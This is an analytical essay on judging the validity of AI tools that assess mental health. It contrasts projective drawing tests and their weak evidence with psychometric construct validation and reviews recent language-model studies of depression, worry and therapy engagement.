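*The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000), the fullest critical review of drawing tests, distinguishes two ways of using a drawing. In the sign approach, a clinician interprets single features, such as large eyes or heavy shading. In the global approach, the clinician adds up many features or rates the whole drawing to get one score for how disturbed the person seems.

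For four decades, reviewers of the sign approach had reached nearly the same conclusion, that the overwhelming majority of signs have negligible or zero validity. One reviewed research from 1967 to 1982 on 30 of Machover's signs and found support for two. Rounded torsos were associated with feminine personality features, and coloured drawings with anxiety. The review found no consistent relation between emphasised ears and paranoia, or between drawn weapons and delinquency.

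Counting supported and unsupported signs this way can be too harsh, because a small study can easily miss a weak effect. Lilienfeld and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that low statistical power would not explain statistically significant results in the wrong direction, which made up 30 of 255 findings in a review of signs of anxiety.

When researchers recorded 36 psychologists interpreting drawings, 22 reached clinical conclusions from them, and 20 of those 22 based at least some of them on signs, although clinicians often say that nobody relies on single signs any more. One psychologist thought that broad shoulders showed the man felt he was carrying "a terrible and heavy load".

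Raters often disagree even about what is in a drawing. For scores on the House-Tree-Person test, one study found correlations between raters from 0.01 to 1.0, with a median of 0.52, and another found a mean of 0.54. These scores describe features visible on the page. A written interpretation consists of judgements about what the features mean, which are harder to make, and Lilienfeld and colleagues found very little research on whether clinicians agree on them.

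When clinicians interpret drawings, they may partly be judging artistic skill. In one study, art teachers rated how hard each part of the body is to draw, and clinicians rated how well adjusted 65 students seemed from their drawings. The harder a body part was to draw, the less well adjusted the students seemed from their drawings of it (r = −0.53). In another study, psychologists trying to identify people with schizophrenia from their drawings did no better than chance and tended to choose the worst drawings, including those by healthy people. A vision model trained on such interpretations could easily make the same mistake.

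Experience did not help much either. When judges tried to tell normal from abnormal children by their family drawings, psychologists with doctorates were right 72% of the time, while trainees and hospital secretaries were both right 61% of the time. An expert who had written two books on the test scored 47%, slightly below chance. That is only one person's score, but several other studies found that training and experience made no significant difference to accuracy. If secretaries do about as well as trainees, a tool that imitates an expert's interpretation is not necessarily skilled.

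Drawings may also make other information less useful. In one small comparison, clinicians judged whether people were psychiatric patients or nurses. They were right 62% of the time using a test in which people copy geometric figures, but 53% of the time when they also had House-Tree-Person drawings.

### The evidence in favour of drawing tests

Global scores have done better than signs. On one 55-item scoring system, 54 children and adolescents with conduct or oppositional disorders differed on average from 54 without by about three quarters of a standard deviation. In another study, an overall rating of a drawn person distinguished children with mood disorders from healthy children, but it did not distinguish children with anxiety disorders. Lilienfeld and colleagues encourage more research on global scoring. They also note that children with conduct disorder score about eight points lower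 on intelligence tests on average, and that intelligence affects how people draw.

Defenders of projective tests have accused Lilienfeld and colleagues of errors and omissions. They argue that the evidence for inkblot tests, and for tests in which people tell stories about pictures, is stronger than the review suggests. Even if they are right, their argument gives little support to drawing tests.

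Two meta-analyses of drawing studies by a Chinese research team provide more recent support. Guo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the screening and predicting characteristics of the house-tree-person drawing test*, combined 30 studies with 6,295 participants. Of 50 drawing features that appeared in at least three studies, 39 were significantly related to mental disorder. Guo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Tree Imagery in Drawing Tests for Screening Mental Disorders*, pooled 42 studies with 8,552 participants and found that 24 of 45 features of drawn trees were significant. Chance alone would have produced only two or three significant features in each meta-analysis.

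Both meta-analyses report odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of drawing the feature are twice as high among people with a disorder as among people without one. In the 2026 analysis, the significant ratios ranged from 1.79 for a tree leaning to the right to 7.07 for a simplified drawing. These effects are larger than the older reviews would suggest, so drawings do contain some information about mental health.

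But the studies behind them are weaker than the totals suggest. All were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people who already had a disorder, or a high questionnaire score, with people who did not. None used drawings to predict who would become ill. The conditions counted as disorders included nicotine addiction and a tendency to ruminate. The researchers analysed only features that several studies had reported, so features that looked useless may have been less likely to be included.

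Publication bias is another concern. When Lilienfeld and colleagues pooled studies that used inkblots, stories or drawings to detect sexual abuse of children, the average effect was 0.51 standard deviations in published studies and 0.24 in unpublished ones. In the 2026 analysis, two of the ten features checked, truncated trees and broken branches, were no longer significant after the team used a standard method to correct for the estimated effect of missing studies.

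The second meta-analysis is not independent confirmation of the first, because it includes 29 of the 30 earlier studies. Some results changed a good deal between the two. The odds ratio for drawing roots fell from 4.35 to 2.23 after the team added studies and regrouped some features, and the result for blackened trees went from not significant to significant. The team rated the quality of one 1994 study at 5 out of 11 in the first analysis and 8 in the second, on what appears to be the same checklist. The 2023 paper also has errors in its headline figures. Its abstract gives an odds ratio of 3.95 for features of the house, but the results table gives 3.09, with 3.95 as the upper end of the margin of error. For features of the person, the reported ratio of 2.16 lies outside its own margin of error, which runs from 2.22 to 3.49.

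Work with children has similar gaps. In *Projective in Time*, Santillo, Morra and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies from 2010 to 2024 that used drawing or story-telling tests at ages 4 to 18. Thirteen gave no data on the reliability or validity of the tests, and the average quality score was 4.4 out of 9. Santillo and colleagues still consider the tests a useful supplement, for instance because they help children talk about difficult experiences. They may well be right, since a drawing can help start a conversation even if nobody can make a diagnosis from it.

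### From a group difference to a statement about one person

An odds ratio compares groups, so a feature with a high odds ratio may still be a poor way to assess individuals. Very small trees, one of the better-supported features in the 2026 analysis, had an odds ratio of 3.93. If 10% of people without a disorder draw one, this odds ratio implies that about 30% of people with a disorder do. If a university screens 1,000 students and 50 of them have a disorder, about 15 of those 50 will draw a very small tree, along with 95 of the other 950. The test will therefore miss about 35 of the 50 students with a disorder, and 95 of the 110 students who draw very small trees will not have one.

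Combining several features could improve on this, but many of them overlap. Someone who draws quickly, for example, will tend to draw a small, simple picture without decoration, and three features with the same cause provide little more information than one. Guo and colleagues call for prospective studies of how much drawings add to other diagnostic information.

A written interpretation also goes much further than a screening result. The 2023 paper describes a very small tree as a sign of loneliness and low self-confidence. The studies it pools counted how often people with and without disorders drew such trees. Those counts cannot show that the people who drew them were lonely, since they might have been tired, poor at drawing or slowed by medication. Experts can also interpret the same feature in opposite ways. Guo and colleagues note that some researchers take a chimney as a sign of family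 conflict and others as a sign of warmth and openness. In their own analysis, drawing a chimney was unrelated to disorder, although a smoking chimney had an odds ratio of 2.27.

An expert's report on one drawing may contain a dozen such statements about childhood, relationships and hidden fears. Even if a meta-analysis found that every feature of the drawing was a valid sign of illness, these statements would still be untested. To validate them, a researcher would have to find out independently whether the person was lonely or feared rejection, and then check whether the report was right more often than a report written about somebody else.

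### Disagreement in ordinary diagnosis

Psychiatric diagnosis has a much better basis than the interpretation of drawings. Its criteria refer to things patients can report and clinicians can observe, such as sleep, mood and how long symptoms have lasted, and the later course of the illness sometimes shows that a diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians still disagree a good deal. In the DSM-5 field trials, which Regier, Narrow and colleagues published in 2013, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, usually within two weeks. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia, but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

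A kappa of 0.28 is low. If two clinicians assess the same patients and each diagnoses depression in 30% of them, a patient diagnosed by one has about a 50% chance of getting the same diagnosis from the other. If they agreed no more than by chance, that figure would be 30%.

Other studies report much better agreement, and a large part of the difference comes from how researchers measure it. *Method Matters* (Chmielewski et al., 2015) compared two ways of measuring agreement using the same structured interview. When a second clinician listened to a recording of the first one's interview, the average kappa was 0.80. When the second clinician interviewed the patient afresh, it was 0.47. The patients' own reports of their symptoms barely changed between the interviews, so changes in their condition do not seem to explain the lower agreement. Two clinicians who ask different follow-up questions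 get different answers, but a clinician listening to a recording hears the same answers as the first.

Estimates of agreement for the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's newer classification, need the same caution. In a field study that Reed and colleagues published in 2018, the two clinicians assessing each patient took part in the same interview. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

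This affects how to read studies of AI tools, since most of them give the experts and the model the same notes or transcripts. For example, the psychiatrists who agreed closely when rating depression from clinical notes were all limited by what whoever wrote the notes had thought to ask. If each had interviewed the patients themselves, they would probably have agreed less.

Illusory correlation also occurs in ordinary diagnosis. *School psychologists' diagnoses of learning disabilities* (1995) describes an experiment in which certified school psychologists received case files with relevant and irrelevant information. They tended to base their diagnoses on false beliefs about what indicates a learning disability. If such beliefs are common in a profession, independent experts will agree on some diagnoses because they make the same mistake.

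### The ceiling that an unreliable reference sets

Disagreement among experts also limits how high a tool can score against any one of them. Call one expert's score for a patient X, and split it into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the average score that all comparable experts would give this patient, and E is this expert's departure from it, which may come from a bad day or an unusual view of one symptom. If E is unrelated to T, the variance of X is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance that belongs to T:

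r = var(T) / var(X)

Now let Y be the tool's score, and assume that the tool does not share this expert's individual errors. Y can then be related to X only through T, so the covariance of Y and X equals that of Y and T. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

corr(Y, X) = corr(Y, T) × √r

No correlation can exceed 1, so the tool's correlation with the expert cannot exceed √r. For the House-Tree-Person scores with a mean reliability of 0.54, this limit is √0.54, or 0.73. Even a tool that gave the average of all experts' scores would correlate at only 0.73 with a single expert's scores. (Lilienfeld and colleagues refer to the same limit, but their paper misprints "square root of reliability" as "square root of validity".) The limit applies to correlations between scores, not to cosine similarity, so it cannot be compared with the average cosine similarity of 0.75 that Wen and colleagues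 reported.

The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no diagnosis if both clinicians make it equally often, because kappa then equals the correlation between their answers. The field-trial kappa for major depression was 0.28, so a tool's correlation with a single clinician's diagnosis could be no higher than 0.53.

An expert's unreliability can make a good tool look poor. If a tool correlates at 0.65 with a single expert whose reliability is 0.54, it correlates at about 0.89 with the average of all experts (0.65 divided by 0.73, the square root of the reliability). A correlation of 0.85 with the same expert would be higher than the expected maximum of 0.73. That would mean that the reliability estimate is wrong for these patients, that the result is a fluke, or that the tool has picked up the expert's personal errors, perhaps because its developers trained it on that expert's reports.

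Researchers can raise the ceiling by averaging the judgements of several experts. The average of k experts has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), so averaging four experts with a reliability of 0.54 each gives a reliability of 0.82 and raises the ceiling to 0.91. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between experts. Any belief they all share, such as the one about eyes and suspicion, is part of T and stays in the average.

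The difference is large for the graphologists. With a correlation of 0.42 between any two of them, the average of ten would have a reliability of 0.88, which most researchers would call excellent. If each one's judgements correlate at 0.12 with the writers' real personality, the average of ten would correlate at about 0.17. Adding more graphologists could not raise this above 0.12/√0.42, or about 0.19, so a tool that reproduced their consensus perfectly would be almost useless for assessing personality, despite its high reliability.

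### When expert consensus is a reasonable standard

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with very different views of expert intuition, concluded in a 2009 paper that it deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that predict what the expert is judging, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice with feedback. A psychiatrist on a ward who judges that a patient is becoming manic will usually learn within days whether the judgement was right. A psychologist who reads a fear of abandonment into a drawing may never get such feedback. Even the patient's agreement is weak evidence, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves.

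Feedback also has to cover patients who do not fit the expected pattern. *Errors/Biases in Clinical* (2021) gives the example of a clinician in an anxiety clinic whose last five patients with panic disorder all had symptoms of an eating disorder. She would probably overestimate how common this is, because those patients come to mind easily. A structured interview reduces the problem because the clinician asks every patient the same questions about eating and records the "no" answers as well. A researcher can then count patients with and without panic disorder who do and do not have eating symptoms, instead of relying on the one memorable combination. The interview also makes clinicians less likely to ask only about what they already expect to find.

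Experts should reach their judgements separately, because a panel that discusses a case first may adopt the opinion of its most senior member. Even separate judgements are not fully independent if the experts learned the same rules from the same handbook. If three experts follow the same school of drawing interpretation, the second and third opinions may add little to the first. Agreement is more convincing when the experts work from different information, for instance when one interviews the patient and another, who doesn't know the result, interviews a close relative.

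The value of a consensus depends on the statement as well as on the experts. If three clinicians read a transcript and agree that the patient mentioned thoughts of suicide, that settles what the patient said. If they agree that she has major depression, they are probably right more often than one clinician alone, but a structured interview would be a better reference standard. If they agree that she will attempt suicide within a year, researchers would have to follow her for that year to find out whether they were right. If they agree that the eyes in a drawing of hers show that she mistrusts her father, their agreement is no evidence until someone has shown that such readings are right more often than chance. A single reference text can contain all four kinds of statement, and a tool's similarity score rises when it matches any of them.

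## The case for validating the tool as a psychological test

Psychologists have spent decades testing measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as depression and intelligence. To test a measure of depression, they work out what pattern of scores to expect if it does measure depression, then check whether the actual scores fit that pattern. Supporters of this approach want to apply it to any AI tool that assesses people. A doctor who reads that a patient is "moderately depressed" may start treatment whether the description came from a questionnaire or a language model, so both should meet the same standard.

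### How validity became an argument about scores

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. It distinguished four kinds of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained construct validity, the committee's main innovation. Predictive and concurrent validity are forms of criterion validity, which is enough for a test meant only to predict who will go into hospital this year. Content validity concerns whether the questions cover the subject, as a driving theory exam should cover road signs as well as speed limits.

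Researchers cannot check a depression score against a single observable event or a fixed body of content, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing such a score against a network of theoretical predictions. For example, depressed people should sleep worse, score higher on other depression measures and, on average, score lower after successful treatment. If the predictions hold, they support both the score and the theory. If one fails, the score, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and researchers need further studies to find out which.

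Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the distinction between convergent and discriminant validity in a 1959 paper. They wanted agreement between methods that were as independent as possible, because two questionnaires may agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure, such as some people's habit of ticking high numbers.

Samuel Messick argued in an influential 1989 chapter that all these kinds of evidence feed into one judgement, about whether evidence and theory justify the conclusions and actions that people base on a test's scores. Messick counted the consequences of testing as part of that evidence. Michael Kane later turned this into a working method, in which researchers write down every inference between a person's answers and the final decision and then test the doubtful ones. For a clinic's depression screen, the inferences might be these:

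1. The model scored this answer correctly.
2. The patient would get about the same score for another answer to a similar question.
3. The score reflects how depressed the patient is in daily life.
4. Patients who score 60 or more should have a longer interview.

A high correlation with a questionnaire supports the third inference but provides little evidence for the fourth. The current American testing standards follow the same logic and list five sources of evidence: a test's content, the processes that produce the responses, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

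Some theorists want a narrower definition of validity. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In their view, correlations are only evidence of validity, and the consequences of using a test are a separate matter. The dispute makes little difference to the studies a developer should run. If a model predicted depression from people's postcodes, its predictions might correlate with depression, but neither side would accept that it had measured anyone's depression.

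### A depression score that tracks anxiety

Suppose 300 patients each write about their past two weeks, and a tool scores each answer for depression and anxiety. Clinicians who haven't seen the scores interview the patients and rate both conditions. The invented correlations below form a multitrait-multimethod matrix, Campbell and Fiske's term for a table of correlations that covers at least two attributes and at least two ways of measuring each.

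| | Tool: depression | Tool: anxiety | Interview: depression | Interview: anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: depression | (0.90) | | | |
| Tool: anxiety | 0.85 | (0.88) | | |
| Interview: depression | 0.60 | 0.59 | (0.86) | |
| Interview: anxiety | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 | (0.87) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that they replace the correlation of 1.0 that each score would have with itself. They should be the highest values in the table, and they are.

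The tool's depression score correlates at 0.60 with clinicians' depression ratings, which on its own would support a claim of convergent validity. However, the score also correlates at 0.60 with their anxiety ratings, so it tracks depression no more closely than anxiety. The tool's depression and anxiety scores correlate at 0.85 with each other, while the clinicians' ratings of the two conditions correlate at only 0.50. The tool probably gives high scores for both conditions to anyone who writes about being miserable.

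One more calculation shows what this means for a clinician. Put the two interview ratings on the same scale and subtract anxiety from depression, so that a positive result means that the patient is more depressed than anxious. The correlation of the tool's depression score with this difference is

(0.60 − 0.60) / √(2 − 2 × 0.50) = 0

The score cannot help decide which problem is more serious. A tool that correlated at 0.70 with depression and 0.35 with anxiety would reach 0.35 on the same calculation. The failing tool might still be useful as a measure of general distress, because the matrix is evidence against labelling the score "depression", not against every use of it.

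Real matrices are harder to interpret because sampling error affects every entry. Psychologists have developed statistical models to separate the effects of attributes from those of methods, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent methods paper, reports that these models can fail to produce a solution and that experts disagree about which one to use. It proposes keeping Campbell and Fiske's original comparisons and applying them to correlations corrected for measurement error.

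### What researchers usually report

Few developers publish anything like this matrix. Arnaout and colleagues examined 135 papers on mental health from the past five years of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Two annotators coded the papers, with a kappa of 0.67 on the half that both coded. Half of the papers relied only on standard language-processing metrics such as accuracy or ROUGE. About half had no human evaluation (52% in the review's table and 54% in its text). Of the papers with human evaluation, 29% involved no mental-health experts. Over a third did not discuss the limits of their own evaluation.

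These figures need careful interpretation because accuracy is a good measure when the labels come from a sound diagnostic interview, and a study of that kind may not need human raters at all. The survey also covers one research community, whose members mostly publish methods and don't claim to have a finished clinical product. But an accuracy figure is only as reliable as the labels it is based on, and it rarely shows whether a depression classifier would also flag people who are anxious.

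For assessment tools, Arnaout and colleagues want convergent and discriminant validity as a minimum. They also ask whether scores relate to outside facts such as a person's functioning, stay stable when they should, and work equally well across cultures and for neurodivergent people. In practice, they want to know whether the tool fits into clinicians' routines, whether patients accept it, whether it improves diagnosis, and whether it still works as patients and language change. They compare this set of checks to a cockpit dashboard, where a pilot can't rely on any single reading.

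The survey illustrates the criteria with two assessment studies, one of depression and worry and one of patients' engagement in therapy. Both studies share researchers with the survey, so their selection is not an independent endorsement. They still deserve a close look because they report much more than a similarity score.

### Depression scores from people's own words

A developer can always find a model that fits the data already collected. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by fixing and publicly registering their models before testing them on new people.

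In August 2020, 963 people recruited online described whether they had been depressed and whether they had been worried over the past two weeks. They answered in four formats: choosing five words from a list, writing five words of their own, writing phrases, and writing a paragraph. They also completed two depression questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the CES-D, and two for anxiety and worry, the GAD-7 and the PSWQ. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They then used ridge regression to predict the questionnaire scores from a weighted sum of those numbers while keeping the weights small.

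In January 2024, the researchers applied the registered models to 145 new people. They had predicted correlations above 0.50 with the matching questionnaires and found 0.60 to 0.79, slightly higher on average than in the first group. This is a strong result because most models lose accuracy on new data, and the first group had written during the pandemic. The table shows the results for the new group, with the PHQ-9 itself in the last row.

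| Answer format | Correlation with PHQ-9 | Correlation of the depression score with itself two weeks later | Correlation of the depression score with mental-health visits | Median time for both topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen words | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 55 seconds |
| Own words | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 120 seconds |
| Phrases | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 133 seconds |
| Paragraph | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 180 seconds |
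| PHQ-9 questionnaire | – | 0.85 | 0.35 | 66 seconds, with the GAD-7 |

Of the four formats, the paragraph agreed least with the PHQ-9 but best tracked visits to health services for mental-health problems. A developer who judged the formats only by their agreement with the questionnaire would have ranked the paragraph last.

The researchers report that scores from the paragraphs matched or beat the questionnaires in 9 of 12 comparisons with sick leave and healthcare visits. But six of those nine come from models that predicted anxiety or worry scores from what people had written about depression. If we compare depression writing only with depression questionnaires, and worry writing only with anxiety and worry questionnaires, the paragraphs match or beat the questionnaires in 5 of 12. The differences are also small for a group of 145 people, in which a correlation of 0.29 has a margin of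 error from about 0.13 to 0.43. More than half of the participants reported no sick leave or visits, so a few people with a lot of either could have had a large effect on the results. Because participants were recalling past sick leave and visits, the study doesn't show that the scores predict future ones.

Campbell and Fiske's requirement that the methods be independent is a bigger problem. Participants wrote about feeling depressed and answered a questionnaire about it minutes later, so someone who wanted to appear well could do so both times. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that writing first may have influenced the questionnaire answers and raised the correlations.

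The models were worst at separating depression from anxiety. Agreement with the questionnaires was highest, at 0.74 to 0.83 in the original group, when the researchers combined all eight answers (four formats on two topics) to predict every questionnaire. But the predicted PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores then correlated with each other at 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the questionnaires themselves. Much as in the invented matrix, the tool was producing nearly the same score for depression and anxiety.

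When the models used only depression writing for depression and only worry writing for anxiety, the correlation between the two scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.65. Some of that drop may be noise, because an unreliable score correlates less with everything. With chosen words, the depression and anxiety scores correlated at 0.64 on the same day, while the correlation between scores taken two weeks apart was only 0.69 for depression and 0.60 for anxiety. A model trained on the difference between people's PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores did better than the invented tool, reaching 0.38 with all eight answers. It can distinguish depression from anxiety to some extent, but not well enough to help much in choosing a treatment.

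Gu and colleagues suggest that the language scores may have been less stable than the questionnaires because the language scores reflected real changes in mood. This is possible, but they did not test it. A researcher could test it by having clinicians interview people at both times, without seeing any scores, and checking whether the language scores changed with the clinicians' ratings.

In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) used the answers of the same 145 people to show that embeddings can produce a testable score without any training on questionnaires. They averaged the embeddings of phrases such as "I felt happy", averaged those of phrases such as "I felt depressed", and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is an axis, a, that runs from depressed to well. A person's score is the position of their text, x,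 along it:

score = x·a / |a|

With two-dimensional embeddings, if the happy phrases average (4, 2) and the depressed ones (1, 6), the axis from depressed to happy is (3, −4), with length 5. A text at (5, 1) scores (15 − 4)/5, or 2.2, and one at (2, 5) scores (6 − 20)/5, or −2.8, closer to the depressed end. The score has a stated meaning that other evidence can contradict, which a cosine similarity with an expert's report lacks.

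The highest correlations with questionnaires were 0.87 for depression and 0.75 for worry, both from short answers rather than paragraphs. These are the best results from many combinations of axis and format, so they are probably somewhat too high. The researchers also built some depression axes from CES-D items and then used the CES-D as one of the tests, which makes agreement more likely.

### An engagement scale for therapy sessions

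In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025) built a measure of how engaged patients are in psychotherapy, following the steps psychologists use to develop a questionnaire. They started from a published theory of engagement and used ChatGPT to write 120 items, such as a request to rate the patient's motivation from 0 to 100. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, then scored 1,131 session transcripts from 155 patients in Germany on every item. The researchers dropped items with poor statistical properties and kept the eight that correlated best with other measures of engagement and outcome.

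Internal consistency was very high, with an omega of 0.953. Omega estimates how much of the variation in a total score comes from something all its items share. But five of the eight items concern homework or effort between sessions. If a model reads one transcript and answers several questions about homework, the answers will agree whether or not they are right. Omega also doesn't show whether another model or a differently worded prompt would give the same ratings.

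Automatic item selection also narrowed the scale. The theory includes the patient's bond with the therapist and work done during sessions, but the program dropped most of that content. The scale might therefore underrate a patient who does no homework but works hard during sessions.

The researchers also tested whether one underlying factor could explain the correlations among the eight items. Three indices of fit were good, but the fourth, the RMSEA, was 0.108 when it should have been 0.08 or less. It rose to 0.135 when they selected items using data from some patients and tested the fit on data from others. They point out that the RMSEA can exaggerate misfit in small models like this one. But some of the misfit may be real, since items that all mention homework are likely to have more in common with one another than with an item on readiness for sessions.

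The study's most persuasive evidence is the correlation between the model's engagement scores and other measures, because those measures came from patients and therapists rather than from the model. Engagement scores correlated at 0.41 with patients' ratings of their own motivation and at 0.39 with therapists' ratings of patients' effort between sessions. For comparison, patients' and therapists' ratings of their working relationship correlated with each other at 0.42. People who see therapy from different positions often agree only moderately, so the model's correlations are about as high as could be expected.

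Patients with higher engagement scores also reported fewer symptoms at session 25, about ten sessions after the average transcript (r = −0.30). Because Eberhardt and colleagues had chosen items partly for their correlation with this outcome, they repeated the analysis using separate patients to choose the items and to test them. The correlation barely held, with a margin of error that ended very close to zero. Arnaout and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as greater symptom improvement. Eberhardt and colleagues do not describe adjusting for how ill patients were at the start, so the more engaged patients may have been less ill all along.

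The study does not test whether scores on the scale correlate with anything the scale should not measure. A patient who talks fluently and agrees with the therapist might get high ratings for engagement without doing anything differently at home. Comparing the scores with how much each patient talked would have been easy, since the transcripts were already available.

The researchers also used cosine similarity to check their transcripts. Automatic transcription had a word error rate of about 27% compared with human transcription, but matching sentences had an average cosine of 0.90, which the researchers took to mean that transcription had preserved the core content. Losing a "not" can change an embedding very little, so checking a sample of sentences about homework by hand would have provided better evidence.

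### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 connect symptoms

A total score can be about right even if a model misunderstands how symptoms go together. In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025) examined this by giving GPT-4 paragraphs about depression by 955 people from the original group in the Gu study. The model filled in the nine PHQ-9 items for each person, first for symptoms the text mentioned and then for the rest. Two psychology experts did the same for 209 of the paragraphs.

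GPT-4's total scores correlated at 0.81 with the experts' scores and at 0.70 with people's own questionnaire scores. The experts' scores correlated at 0.83 with each other but at only 0.68 with the questionnaire. Both the model and the experts had read only a paragraph by each person, and their scores agreed more closely with each other than with the writer's questionnaire score. A study that used only the experts as its standard would have overstated the model's accuracy.

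Most symptoms were related to one another in GPT-4's scores much as they were in people's own reports. The main exception was suicidal thoughts, which had clearly weaker links to the other symptoms in GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 found suicidal thoughts mentioned in the text in fewer than 6% of cases, and in those its scores correlated at 0.75 with people's own reports. The correlation was 0.21 when it had to infer them. About 40% of participants reported at least some suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, but GPT-4 gave only 12% a score above zero.

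The experts did no better on this item. Their ratings correlated with the questionnaire at 0.30, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4, so the problem is at least partly the question. People asked whether they have been depressed often don't mention suicidal thoughts. No reader can reliably infer what they left out, so a tool meant to detect suicide risk has to ask about it.

GPT-4 also rarely gave the highest fatigue score. It did so for 0.4% of people, while 35% gave themselves that score on the questionnaire. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.59 with people's own fatigue ratings, because a correlation doesn't fall when all the scores are too low.

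Many of the links between GPT-4's symptom scores reflect the model's assumptions about depressed people in general, because the text mentioned a given symptom only about a quarter of the time on average. When a symptom wasn't mentioned, the prompt instructed GPT-4 to estimate its score from the symptoms it had already found. These links are useful for finding faulty assumptions, as with suicidality, but they are not evidence that a particular patient has the inferred symptoms.

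GPT-5's scores correlated slightly less well with the questionnaire than GPT-4's did, at 0.68 for the total and lower for every symptom. For trouble concentrating, the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.33. Both models are now out of date, but the comparison shows that evidence of validity for one model doesn't automatically apply to a newer one, so developers who replace the model inside a tool have to test the scores again.

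### Questionnaires are imperfect standards

Critics can object that this work only replaces a fallible expert with a fallible questionnaire. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that psychologists often use measures without adequate evidence of construct validity, and that it is unclear what criteria a measure must meet to count as valid. The GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire used as a standard in the Gu study, itself does badly on Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. It correlated more strongly with the two depression questionnaires (0.82 and 0.85) than with the worry questionnaire (0.76).

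Questionnaires can also leave things out. Gu and colleagues cite research in which people with depression most often named "mental pain" as the hardest part of it to live with, yet none of the questionnaires in their study covers it. A model trained to reproduce PHQ-9 scores will reflect such pain only where it correlates with the listed symptoms. If the model's score then differs from the questionnaire's, the model's score might be the more accurate one.

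Cronbach and Meehl noted that the first successful intelligence test gained acceptance because its results agreed with teachers' judgements of their pupils. Once other evidence also supported the test, a teacher's contrary opinion no longer counted as proof that the test was wrong. A new measure can thus start from a flawed standard and eventually improve on it, but only if it relates more closely than the old standard does to facts that neither determines, such as later hospital admissions.

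Researchers can also build a better standard from several sources. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) had two or three experienced psychotherapists rate how much support each person needed, from 1 for none to 5 for a potential crisis. The therapists had information collected over time, including questionnaires, a clinical interview and the person's history. In 212 people, the scores of a preregistered model developed on 600 others correlated at 0.82 with the therapists' average rating. The model's scores also correlated at 0.62 to 0.77 with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress and suicidality. Its input included answers to a direct question about suicidal thoughts.

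This is better evidence than agreement with a single questionnaire, though 0.82 probably overstates the model's performance. The therapists' information included people's written answers, the same kind of material the model used, so both may have been responding to the same sentences. About half of the participants were recruited because they reported a diagnosis, and mixing well and unwell people makes high correlations more likely. The model's correlations with four different questionnaires fell in a similar range, which suggests that it measures distress in general and is therefore much better suited to scoring need for support than to diagnosis.

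Another limitation is that the Gu, Ganesan and Wiebel studies share several researchers. Ganesan and colleagues disclose that two of these researchers co-founded a company that uses language assessments to diagnose mental-health problems. Registering studies in advance makes it harder to select favourable results, but teams with no stake in the method should repeat the work.

### Reports without a score

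Psychological testing standards apply even to the many tools that write a page of prose. Researchers can't correlate a whole page with an outcome, but they can test the particular statements a clinician acts on, one at a time.

Suppose a tool writes reports on 200 people and describes 80 of them as lonely. All 200 have also completed a loneliness questionnaire that was not part of the tool's input. If 48 of the 80 score as lonely (60%), compared with 30 of the other 120 (25%), the description is informative. If the share is 39% in both groups, the description is no better than a guess, however perceptive the report seems. Researchers can test "sleeps badly" in the same way against a sleep diary, and "fears rejection" against an interview by someone who has not read the report.

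Evaluators can test reliability in the same way. Suppose the same person makes two drawings a week apart, and the tool writes a report on each. If only one report calls the person lonely, that statement depends too much on the occasion.

This takes work, because a report with twelve statements needs twelve tests. With that many, one statement may look accurate by luck, so researchers should name the important statements in advance. Some statements, such as "longs for harmony in an uncertain world", have no conceivable test. Researchers should report how many there are, because a tool could otherwise look accurate when its report contains only three safe claims and the rest can't be checked.

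The best written interpretations are more than lists because they explain how a patient's problems fit together, and these explanations can also be tested. If a report attributes a patient's insomnia to losing a job, the insomnia should have begun after the job loss. An explanation based on false statements about the patient is wrong, even if it is coherent.

### New patients and new settings

The engagement scale shows how much a tool's validity can depend on where researchers developed it. Therapists at the German clinic practised a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which homework is a normal part. In a therapy without homework, most of the eight items would have little to measure, and every patient might seem disengaged. A new clinic could not discover this problem from the original results.

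The 2024 test of the language models for depression included only people who spoke English as a first language, most of whom lived in the United Kingdom. On average, participants' symptoms were below the usual clinical cut-offs. The study therefore doesn't show how the models would score people on a psychiatric ward or people writing in a second language.

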